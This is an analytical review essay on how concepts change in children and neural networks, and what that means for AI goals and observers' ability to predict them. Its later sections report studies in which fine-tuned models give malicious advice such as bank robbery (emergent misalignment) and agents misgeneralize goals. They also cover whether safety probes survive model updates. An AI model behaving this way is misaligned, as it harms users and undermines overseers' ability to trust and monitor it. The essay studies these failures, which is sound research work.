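A method that is good at finding structure may find it where there is none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used a language model to describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. In many cases the scores were similar to those for trained models, even though the random networks had learned nothing.

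This makes sense because text already has a lot of structure, and even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. But features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as comparing them with features from a random network.

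Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random dictionaries. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point throughout training. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When used to edit facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a dictionary's features match the network's own concepts.

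Research on word meaning has had similar trouble. A common method represents each word in each decade by a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words appear near it. The researcher rotates one decade's vectors to fit the next decade's as closely as possible, then calculates how far each word has moved:

distance = 1 − **x**·**y** / (‖**x**‖‖**y**‖)

If a word's vector moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine distance between the old and new vectors is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If it moves to (−4, 3) instead, the distance is 1. The word "gay" moved a long way in the twentieth century as its main meaning changed from "cheerful" to "homosexual". The rotation used to align the vectors from two periods tends to keep most words in place, so it could hide a change that affected the whole vocabulary.

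*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) used word embeddings to propose two laws: common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, and words with many meanings change faster. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested both by shuffling a century of English fiction so that every "decade" contained text from all ten. No word could change meaning between these artificial decades, but the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.747, almost the same as the −0.748 in the real decades.

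Rare words seem to change meaning mostly because of sampling error. Suppose a word appears near "sea" 10% of the time in every decade. In a sample of 20,000 uses, the measured figure will nearly always be between 9% and 11%. In a sample of 20 uses, it could easily be 5% or 15%, so the figure for a rare word will vary from decade to decade even if its meaning is fixed.

Frequency may still have some effect. It accounted for 67% of the variation in apparent change in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reduced the noise by training on 32 resampled versions of another historical collection and averaging across them. The real and shuffled texts then gave clearly different results.

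Bhatia and colleagues applied the same idea to crosscoders. They trained a second, "null" crosscoder on sentences drawn at random from all the periods, so its period labels were meaningless. They accepted the distinction between shared and period-specific features only if the real crosscoder had at least twice as many period-specific features as the null one. However, they don't report the two numbers, so readers can't tell how far the result exceeded that threshold. They also tracked the words "road" and "water" alongside political terms such as "migration". A trend that appears for all these words probably comes from the collection of speeches or the language model, not from a change in political concepts.

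### Tests that teach

Questions about smaller and smaller pieces of rice may change a child's mind during the interview. An experimenter can measure this effect by giving the first test to only half of the participants. Suppose students tested before and after a lesson average 70% on the final test, while students tested only after the lesson average 60%. If the students were assigned to the two groups at random, the first test probably accounts for the ten-point difference, perhaps because it drew attention to what the lesson would cover.

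A model can learn from examples in a test prompt even though its weights don't change. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Lu and others tested models such as GPT-3 on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks that had seemed to show emergent abilities. Newer models need examples much less, but researchers who include them should also test without them, because otherwise they may mistake something the model learned during the test for something it already knew.

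A probe with enough freedom can also learn the task itself, by memorising which activations go with which labels, even if the network doesn't represent the concept. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels and training the probe again. He and colleagues found that with shuffled labels, their probes got less than 56% right on questions where guessing would get 50%. They also trained probes on the words of the prompt alone, to see whether the answer was obvious from the input.

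High accuracy can make even a sound probe look better than it is. Bhatia and colleagues trained a probe to recognise types of speech act in German, and it was right 95% of the time. But 90% of the sentences belonged to the same type, so a program that always chose that type would have been right 90% of the time.

### Knowledge that one test misses

In a study published in 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann bought fruit and snacks from five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The children worked out 98% of the prices correctly. When the researchers later gave them similar sums as written exercises, they got only 37% right. The multiplication they did while selling had little connection with the multiplication they had learned at school. Someone who saw them in only one setting would have either underestimated their ability or overestimated how widely they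 could use it.

Dictionaries of features can have a similar gap. Paulo and Belrose describe how a feature for words that start with "L" may stay inactive for "lion" because a feature for "lion" activates instead. A researcher who looked only at the general feature might conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "lion". Removing the general feature might also have little effect on answers about lions, because the "lion" feature still carries the information.

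A mind may also be unable to report a change. Siegler and Stern's second-graders used an arithmetic shortcut before they said they were using it, and Pythia's activations distinguished singular from plural before its answers did. The retrained models that scored near zero on multiple-choice questions failed to answer in the right format, so their scores showed almost nothing about what they knew of history or chemistry.

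It helps to test the same idea in several ways, for example through predictions, explanations, practical choices and, for networks, probes and ablation. If the results differ, averaging them would hide the differences, which are the most interesting part. A researcher could instead teach the idea in one form and see whether performance improves in the others. If it doesn't, the learner probably holds the idea in separate pieces.

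### What a convincing claim would have to pass

Suppose researchers claim that a network once had a single concept covering both heat and temperature, and that this later split in two. They would need to pass at least these controls:

1. Before looking at the results, they write down what they would expect from a split, from a new belief about one unchanged concept, and from two new concepts unrelated to the old one.
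2. They find one feature before the change and two afterwards with most random seeds. Dictionaries fitted repeatedly to a single checkpoint don't show the same apparent split.
3. They find far fewer splits in a network with random weights, and in a null crosscoder trained on activations from shuffled checkpoints.
4. The change appears in several training runs and under scores that give partial credit. If the researchers call it sudden, they have enough checkpoints to show that it was.
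5. Ablation confirms that the network used the early feature for both quantities and uses the later ones separately.
6. The later network can solve unfamiliar problems that require the distinction, such as how much ice a hot stone will melt, without worked examples in the prompt. It can do so with different wording and in different formats.
7. Answers about melting, mixing and thermometers change together, while answers about unrelated topics of similar difficulty do not.

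In a study of children, the researchers would replace the controls on features with follow-up questions and add a comparison group that takes only the final test. Few studies could run every control, and which ones matter most depends on the claim. A change may be real even if the study fails a control, since noisy data or a weak method can hide it. For example, if the real crosscoder doesn't pass the comparison with their null crosscoder, Bhatia and colleagues treat the claimed difference between periods as unsupported, but they don't conclude that the periods were the same.

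## What happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change?

Suppose the Florentine experimenters had told an assistant to keep the degree of heat in a tub of ice and water constant. In a warm room the ice slowly melts, but the temperature stays at 32 °F as long as some ice is left. An assistant who has learned from Black to distinguish temperature from quantity of heat could take "degree of heat" to mean temperature and leave the tub alone, or take it to mean quantity of heat and pack the tub in straw to keep heat out. The instruction doesn't determine which reading is right, because the experimenters had a single concept covering both.

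The assistant could ask what the tub was for, but an artificial agent may have only a utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. These states belong to the agent's ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a new ontology, the old utility function assigns no numbers to the new states. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms. It then can't tell which plans would achieve its goal until it has translated the goal into the new ontology.

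### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc devised a translation method for simple ontologies called finite state models. Such a model lists the possible states of the world, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent's sensors give it a signal. The chance of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the chance of each signal depends on the new state.

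The method looks for a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. For each new state *j*, φ gives the probability φᵢⱼ that it corresponds to the old state *i*. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is *U*∘φ, which means applying φ first and then *U*:

*U*′(*j*) = Σ φᵢⱼ *U*(*i*)

So the utility of a new state is a weighted average of the utilities of the old states it corresponds to.

De Blanc chooses φ, together with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, one can translate the starting state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The two models should also predict similar signals. The quantity to minimise is

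Σ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *T*ˣ is the table of probabilities for moving between states after action *x*, *A* is the table of probabilities for signals, and the sums are over actions. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that really follow another. It is zero if the two sets match, and infinite if the prediction rules out something that can happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the signal terms, so the sizes of the tables don't match. The one above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

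He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program started from random values of φ and φ⁻¹ and kept making small changes that improved the fit. The best φ from ten runs was:

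| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the old fourth place had any utility, so the new places have the utilities in the last row of the table: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent therefore still goes to the right end. De Blanc mentions a less natural alternative, in which the agent stops one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought. This alternative fits the sensor readings badly. If φ matched the new fifth place with the old third place, the old model would predict that an agent there sees neither end, when it actually sees the right end, and the divergence would be infinite.

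The translation is imperfect in the middle of the corridor. A step to the right from the third place in the new model always leads to the fourth, but translating through the old model gives a 36% chance of reaching the fourth place and a 50% chance of reaching the right end.

This matters little to an agent that wants to be at the right end, which it can recognise by sight. If its goal had instead been the old third place, its new utilities would be the third row of the table, so it would go to the new fourth place and treat the middle as about half as good. That value comes from how the two models fit together and isn't evidence of what the programmer wanted.

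### What the map leaves open

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to certain ontologies, takes too much computation for large ones, and requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions. He also left open how to treat continuous models and models with different time steps.

A later critic made two objections. One is that an agent shouldn't need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new ontology usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for converting Newtonian velocities and accelerations. The objection seems right for physics, but a child who starts to distinguish weight from density gets no such rules.

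The more serious objection is that *U*∘φ can be too coarse. Imagine an agent that wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, so that *U*(*x*) = *x*. It then learns to distinguish positions ten times as finely, so they now run from 0 to 99. If φ simply drops the last digit, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, and the agent has no reason to go on from 90 to 99. A smooth function such as *x*/10 − 0.45 seems closer to the original goal, and its average over each group of ten positions equals the old utility. De Blanc's φ can be smoother than dropping the last digit, because it uses probabilities, but his criterion doesn't require it to be.

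The critic suggested choosing the most plausible new utility function whose averages agree with the old one. To decide what is plausible, the agent needs preferences about its preferences, for example that nearby states should have similar utilities. These can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent is cautious about losing money and then discovers a resource it had never heard of. Its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be cautious about losing that resource too.

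### Does new understanding bring new goals?

In 2022, Benson-Tilsen argued that an agent's goals face a threat beyond the difficulty of translating them into new concepts. On his account, a mind that has large effects on the world must gain a lot of understanding it didn't have before. If it fully integrates this understanding, its concepts change, and so do the values that depend on them. If it doesn't, a partly separate agency has to interpret and apply the understanding, and the original agent is in conflict with that agency. The mind therefore has to accept a change in its values, conflict, or some of each.

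Whether new concepts change an agent's values depends on what "values" means. Benson-Tilsen uses the word very broadly, for something like any control that part of a mind exerts over the rest of the mind or the world, and he admits that his terms are loose. In this sense almost any useful learning changes a mind's values, because the new knowledge controls some of what the mind does. But people who worry about an AI system's values usually mean what it is ultimately trying to achieve. An engineer who learns relativity will correct the clocks on a navigation satellite and still want travellers to find their way. The agent in the corridor also kept its goal. New concepts can make an old goal ambiguous, and the agent then has to settle the ambiguity somehow, but this doesn't show that its values must change.

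Benson-Tilsen says it isn't clear that values have to change. He suggests that the agent might keep judging outcomes by its old concepts, and act on its new understanding only when the consequences have an unambiguous meaning in the old ones. In de Blanc's corridor, an agent that wanted to reach the old third place could accept a plan that leads to the new fourth place, but not one that leads to the middle.

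When an agent learns new concepts, it may discover consequences of its plans that its old goal doesn't cover. Suppose someone who has never heard of radioactivity wants a warm house, and a physicist offers them a lump of radium, which gives off heat. The person's concepts cover warmth but not radiation. A rule that ignored consequences outside the old concepts would accept the radium. Rejecting every plan with such a consequence would rule out the radium, but it would also rule out an ordinary fire, since modern physics describes that in unfamiliar terms too. It would be better to trace the consequences until they reach something the old concepts cover, such as people falling ill. But only someone who understands radioactivity can do this, and the person who wants a warm house can't check the answer without learning some physics.

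Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that, within a single mind, the parts that rely on a piece of understanding without sharing it can't be sure that its advice is neutral. The mind can check by rediscovering the idea for itself, but that takes a lot of work. So his suggestion is only as safe as the new understanding is trustworthy, and his claim about separate agency bears directly on whether it can be trusted.

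That claim is too strong for simple kinds of understanding. A tide table has no goals. Benson-Tilsen would say that the table means nothing until a mind uses it, but that can be the same mind that was there before. He agrees that when someone works a new idea into their thinking, the agency stays roughly the same. A separate agency becomes necessary when understanding arrives faster than the mind can integrate it. He also makes a good argument that if a problem is hard enough, a program found by computer search that solves it may have to be good at gaining understanding in general, and such a program may well have goals of its own.

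Even so, separate agencies don't always conflict. A patient relies on a surgeon's understanding without sharing it, and both usually want the operation to succeed. The dilemma is more convincing as a trade-off. A mind can integrate new ideas slowly enough to check what happens to its goals, or it can learn faster by relying on advice it can't check.

### Goals about the agent's own sensations

An agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its goal concerns only its percepts, the signals it receives. The idealised agent AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. Those numbers will still be defined however often AIXI revises its beliefs about atoms.

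De Blanc rejects this solution because programmers want an agent to change the world, and use reward only as a proxy for those changes. An agent that wanted to *see* the right end of the corridor could succeed by hanging a picture of it in front of its camera.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining the goal in terms of the world again, rather than percepts. The programmers describe the objects they care about, and the agent looks for something that fits the description in whatever model of the world it learns. This brings back the crisis, because the description may fit nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A goal about percepts avoids this problem because it is always defined, but it may be the wrong goal.

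### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked at Aligned AI, accepts that goals have to be about the world and asks how an agent could extend them. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation", which carries them over to a new situation. He places all such changes on a continuum, from easy cases, such as deciding that a repainted car is still a car, to changes of ontology that can leave it very unclear what to do.

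Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. Energy in relativity clearly continues the concept of energy in Newton's physics, though the two aren't quite the same. Other concepts have several successors. Armstrong thinks the everyday idea of a hot or cold day has two, the physicist's temperature and the sensation neuroscientists study. If you had promised to keep a guest warm, you would have to choose between maintaining a certain temperature and keeping the guest comfortable.

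His method has the agent produce several candidate goals before anyone chooses between them. In one of his examples, every smiling face in a set of training pictures has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". An AI system rewarded for happy pictures could rely on the faces or on the words. When it meets a frowning face labelled "happy", it should recognise that the face and the word no longer match, and consider both smiling faces and the word "happy" as possible goals. It could then ask a person, or act cautiously by looking for something that does fairly well on both.

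Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that there are always too many candidates. If everything Filan has done fits a wish for a high bank balance, it fits equally well a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that grows every day, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. No compromise would satisfy both. This is Goodman's puzzle about *kangadile* applied to goals. Armstrong answered that an agent should ignore sudden reversals for which it has no evidence, much as people do when they make predictions. He would favour candidates that are simple and that agree with what people say about how their values ought to behave. That is sensible, but it means the agent needs some human values before it can extend the rest. Armstrong also thinks the harder task is getting the right candidate onto the list, and he says no theory guarantees success.

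Armstrong's company tried the method on CoinRun, a simple video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had described agents trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often missed it and went on to the end, as if their goal had been to get there. They did this less often if the coin had sometimes been elsewhere during training.

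Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained one agent in the usual way and another with their own method. The second agent explored 50 levels in which the coin was in random places, without receiving any reward, and came up with two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by picking one of two pictures. All the agents then played 50,000 new levels:

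| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Usual training | 59.1% |
| Two candidates, maximises their average | 65.4% |
| Two candidates, a person chooses | 71.7% |

This is encouraging, since a single choice by a person made the agent much more likely to get the coin. But some of the improvement may come from practice, because after the choice this agent practised in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen goal as its reward, and the agent with the usual training didn't. The method is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check why it produced those two candidates. And the test is near the easy end of Armstrong's continuum, because the coin looked the same and only its position changed.

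### Concepts with a guaranteed counterpart

Armstrong's candidates come from trying things out. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when a concept is mathematically guaranteed to have a counterpart in another ontology, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ by a latent variable, meaning one that they don't observe directly, but their latent variables may be completely different. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers. The theorem uses two conditions:

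- **Mediation:** once you know the latent variable, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

The proof has two directions. First, because Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's variable on their own, her variable is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice's variable is guaranteed a counterpart in both cases only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

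Temperature is the standard example. If a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can estimate that temperature very precisely from either of two separate chunks of the gas. Once you know it, knowing the details of one chunk gives you almost no information about the details of the other. But you can't work out the speed of a particular molecule in one chunk from the other chunk.

This theorem applies to de Blanc's agent that has to maintain a temperature. If the new ontology makes the same predictions about the two chunks and fully explains how they are connected, it must contain a counterpart of temperature, even if it doesn't mention atoms. A function *f* then maps the new variable to the old one, and the agent can apply its old utility function to the result. This has the same form as *U*∘φ, but here the theorem guarantees that the map exists.

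The conditions only need to hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that any variable that explains the connection between the batches determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

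Small violations of the requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions matter much more. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by Wentworth and Lorell, describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million, but Alice's natural latent is the whole message while Bob's contains nothing.

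The guarantee covers only parts of the world where the old and new models' predictions still agree. This is a serious limitation here, because an agent often changes its ontology after evidence that its old predictions were wrong. The guarantee may be enough for the temperature of a room, since quantum physics hardly changes what we expect there. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents that limits the mismatch, but the limit gets weaker as the number of observed variables grows.

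The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has developed a more general theory, called condensation, for models with many latent variables that each explain a different group of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of condensation. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives conditions under which the latent variables of different models correspond.

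The agent still has to find the map itself, and these theorems don't show that the things people care about most are natural latents. It is easy to name two chunks of gas that each reveal the temperature, but much harder to name two parts of the world that each reveal whether a society is fair.

### Networks without a written goal

De Blanc's agent has a utility function that someone can read and translate. A trained network usually has only weights, and it produces an output for any input, so an undefined goal never forces it to stop. If its features change during training, the weights that turn those features into actions change too. Its behaviour would change as a result, and an observer might not be able to tell whether the network had reinterpreted an old goal or acquired a new one.

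Researchers can still ask whether a network acts as if it had stable goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They trained 96 of these on one object and then on another. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to reach, and recorded which it reached first.

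For each agent, they gave every object a score so that the chance of choosing *A* over *B* was

1 / (1 + e^−(score of *A* − score of *B*))

If *A* scores one point more than *B*, for example, the agent should choose *A* about 73% of the time. For 89.73% of the pairs the researchers had kept aside, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences even where training hadn't required any.

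Agents also still valued features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second had none of those features. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new object's other feature less than they would have otherwise. Old goals therefore influenced which new ones these agents acquired. However, Brown and Young measured the agents' preferences, not their concepts. They described the objects by colour and shape, which may not be how the networks represented them, and the second stage of training may not have changed the networks' features much.

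Even if a network's concepts stay the same, its training may not determine what its goal is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't reward answers about sunshine for being true. One system might learn to say what it believes, and another to say what the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers' judgements are correct, the two get the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Their theorem doesn't rule out methods that also examine the network's internals.

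De Blanc's problem applies more directly to language models that act on written instructions. Like the assistant with the tub of ice, such a model has to interpret the words with the concepts it has. If its developers replace it with a version that has different concepts, the same instruction may lead to different actions.

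## How far can an observer predict an AI system whose concepts are changing?

Developers who replace a language model with a version that has different concepts want to predict how the new version will respond to their instructions. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can do this for a mind that is going far beyond what people understand. Other researchers are more hopeful, partly because separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways, and partly because people have learned some concepts from a machine.

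### The argument from changed context

Alice usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs but doesn't get out a bowl. Then she notices some green bananas on the counter and goes to the cupboard for the Cheerios after all. To explain this, you can ask what you would have to believe to act the same way. Alice probably thought the Cheerios had run out, then realised from the bananas that someone had been shopping.

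Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *gemini modeling*, contrasts predicting what a person will conclude with predicting where a tree will fall. Your idea of the tree's weight has no weight itself. But if Alice believes there are Cheerios in the cupboard, you can hold nearly the same belief, and it will lead you to much the same conclusions. He calls this gemini modelling because the observer has a twin of the other person's idea.

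The case for pessimism in Benson-Tilsen (2023) builds on this example. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People often understand another mind by running their own copy of one of its ideas.
2. The copy works out in the same way only if its context is similar enough in both minds. The context includes the other ideas, habits and goals that the idea connects with.
3. A mind that gains a lot of new understanding changes this context, especially if the novelty is diasystemic and shifts much of the mind at once.
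4. The observer's copy therefore becomes misleading, even for ideas that have not themselves changed.

Something similar happens in computer programs. Suppose one line adds tax to a price, and another part of the program calculates the tax. If a programmer raises the tax rate from 10% to 20%, the line turns a price of 100 into 120 instead of 110, even though the line itself is unchanged. Someone who had studied only that line would predict the wrong total.

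Benson-Tilsen adds that the observer may not notice the change. Suppose set theorists developed a powerful new way of thinking that showed up first in their set theory. People who can't follow set theory would see only that the set theorists were thinking about something. New ways of thinking also help produce more new ways of thinking, so the observer keeps falling further behind.

The premises are plausible, but the third is a matter of degree. You can still predict where a friend will have lunch after she has learned quantum mechanics. Benson-Tilsen is thinking of much larger and faster changes, but he doesn't say how much change would prevent prediction. His argument also covers only one way of predicting. An observer can treat a mind more like the tree and extrapolate from measurements, as researchers do with probes. But they fit a probe to a network at one moment, so it may also fail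 when the rest of the network changes.

### What stays predictable

Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. When Garry Kasparov studies a chess position, his understanding of it keeps changing as he has new ideas. You probably can't predict his moves, but you can predict that he will win. A problem may also have a single answer that anyone can check. If an AI system finds the two prime factors of a large number, you can multiply them and ignore how it found them. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a more impressive case. A computer can check the formal version, whatever concepts the system used.

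An observer can also know something general about a mind's beliefs without knowing what those beliefs will be. For instance, one can prove that under certain conditions a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule will probably end up with correct beliefs. If an observer knew that an agent ultimately wanted only one thing, they would also know what it would use any new ability for. However, this knowledge can go out of date if the agent changes how it makes decisions, or goes through an ontological crisis that leaves its goal ambiguous.

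Other knowledge is safe because it is limited in scope. An AI system might know about an obscure species of grass that no person has heard of, but this would hardly matter unless the grass were extremely poisonous. Nobody fully understands why AlphaZero makes some of its moves, but it only plays board games. Benson-Tilsen contrasts such limited knowledge with science, which keeps extending to new phenomena. He also warns that pieces of knowledge that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as the steps for building a nuclear weapon out of junk in a garage.

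These exceptions cover a lot of useful work, including proofs and programs with precise specifications. They don't help much with open-ended advice, where people may disagree about what a good result is or have to wait years to see the result.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment shows how badly people can predict the effects of a small change to a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) using 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

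Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

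The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, then turned each one up to see how it affected the model's answers. The ten with the strongest effects included one they called the toxic persona feature, which responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, and several that responded to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

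Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the model's tendency to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other habits. If this is right, emergent misalignment is mainly a change in which existing concepts the model uses.

However, Wang and colleagues fitted the autoencoder to text from the model's original training, so it could detect increased activity in old features but not a new feature that formed during fine-tuning. Similarly, the Florentine experimenters, who didn't distinguish heat from temperature, would have had trouble recognizing that distinction in Black's student.

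*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides better evidence. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers, described as coming from either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. These differences gave a small set of directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers when Nadaf altered these directions.

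| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No harmful fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

Removing the old directions prevented misalignment, which suggests that fine-tuning could not easily create a new concept of a malicious character. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was training on, so it may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, new or old. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so by then the model may have had other ways to produce it. These results all come from a single model.

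Other studies found changes in similar features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across several models and kinds of harmful data. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. But most of the features that changed strongly had no obvious connection to alignment.

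*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that the model gets worse at keeping different characters apart. This would be closer to a conceptual change, because the model would be losing distinctions it used to make. The paper proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as each character would have before the fine-tuning. If the assistant still became malicious, misalignment would not require the model to lose those distinctions.

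For now, a change in the use of existing concepts seems the best explanation. It also fits how easily Wang and colleagues reversed the effect. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave malicious answers only 0.1% of the time.

This is evidence against the hope that stable concepts will make a model predictable. GPT-4o presumably knew about bank robbery all along, but a change in the character it was playing changed what it did with that knowledge. Benson-Tilsen's argument describes this kind of failure, although he expected new understanding to cause it.

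However, the change left early signs. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, the toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers knew to watch this feature because they had already studied misaligned models. But even when they looked only at the fine-tuning data, this feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 that increased most, so a careful observer might have noticed them without knowing what to expect.

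Some of the variation between questions is also predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Nadaf found that the first step of fine-tuning predicted how far the model would shift towards a misaligned answer on each question after 375 steps (correlation about 0.8). But the prediction worked about as well when the training data presented the code as educational, so it mostly identified questions on which the model was easy to shift.

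Predicting the new character as a whole is harder. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that we can't infer how coherent a character will be from the idea that the model selects it from those it has learned. A model that gives criminal advice about money may or may not describe itself as malicious.

### Do probes survive further training?

If an observer can't share a model's concepts, a probe that keeps working as the model changes would help. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect things such as harmful requests and personal information, then changed the models but not the probes. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

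Storing the models' weights less precisely, which reduces the computing resources needed to run them, lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information did worst, and probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording did best.

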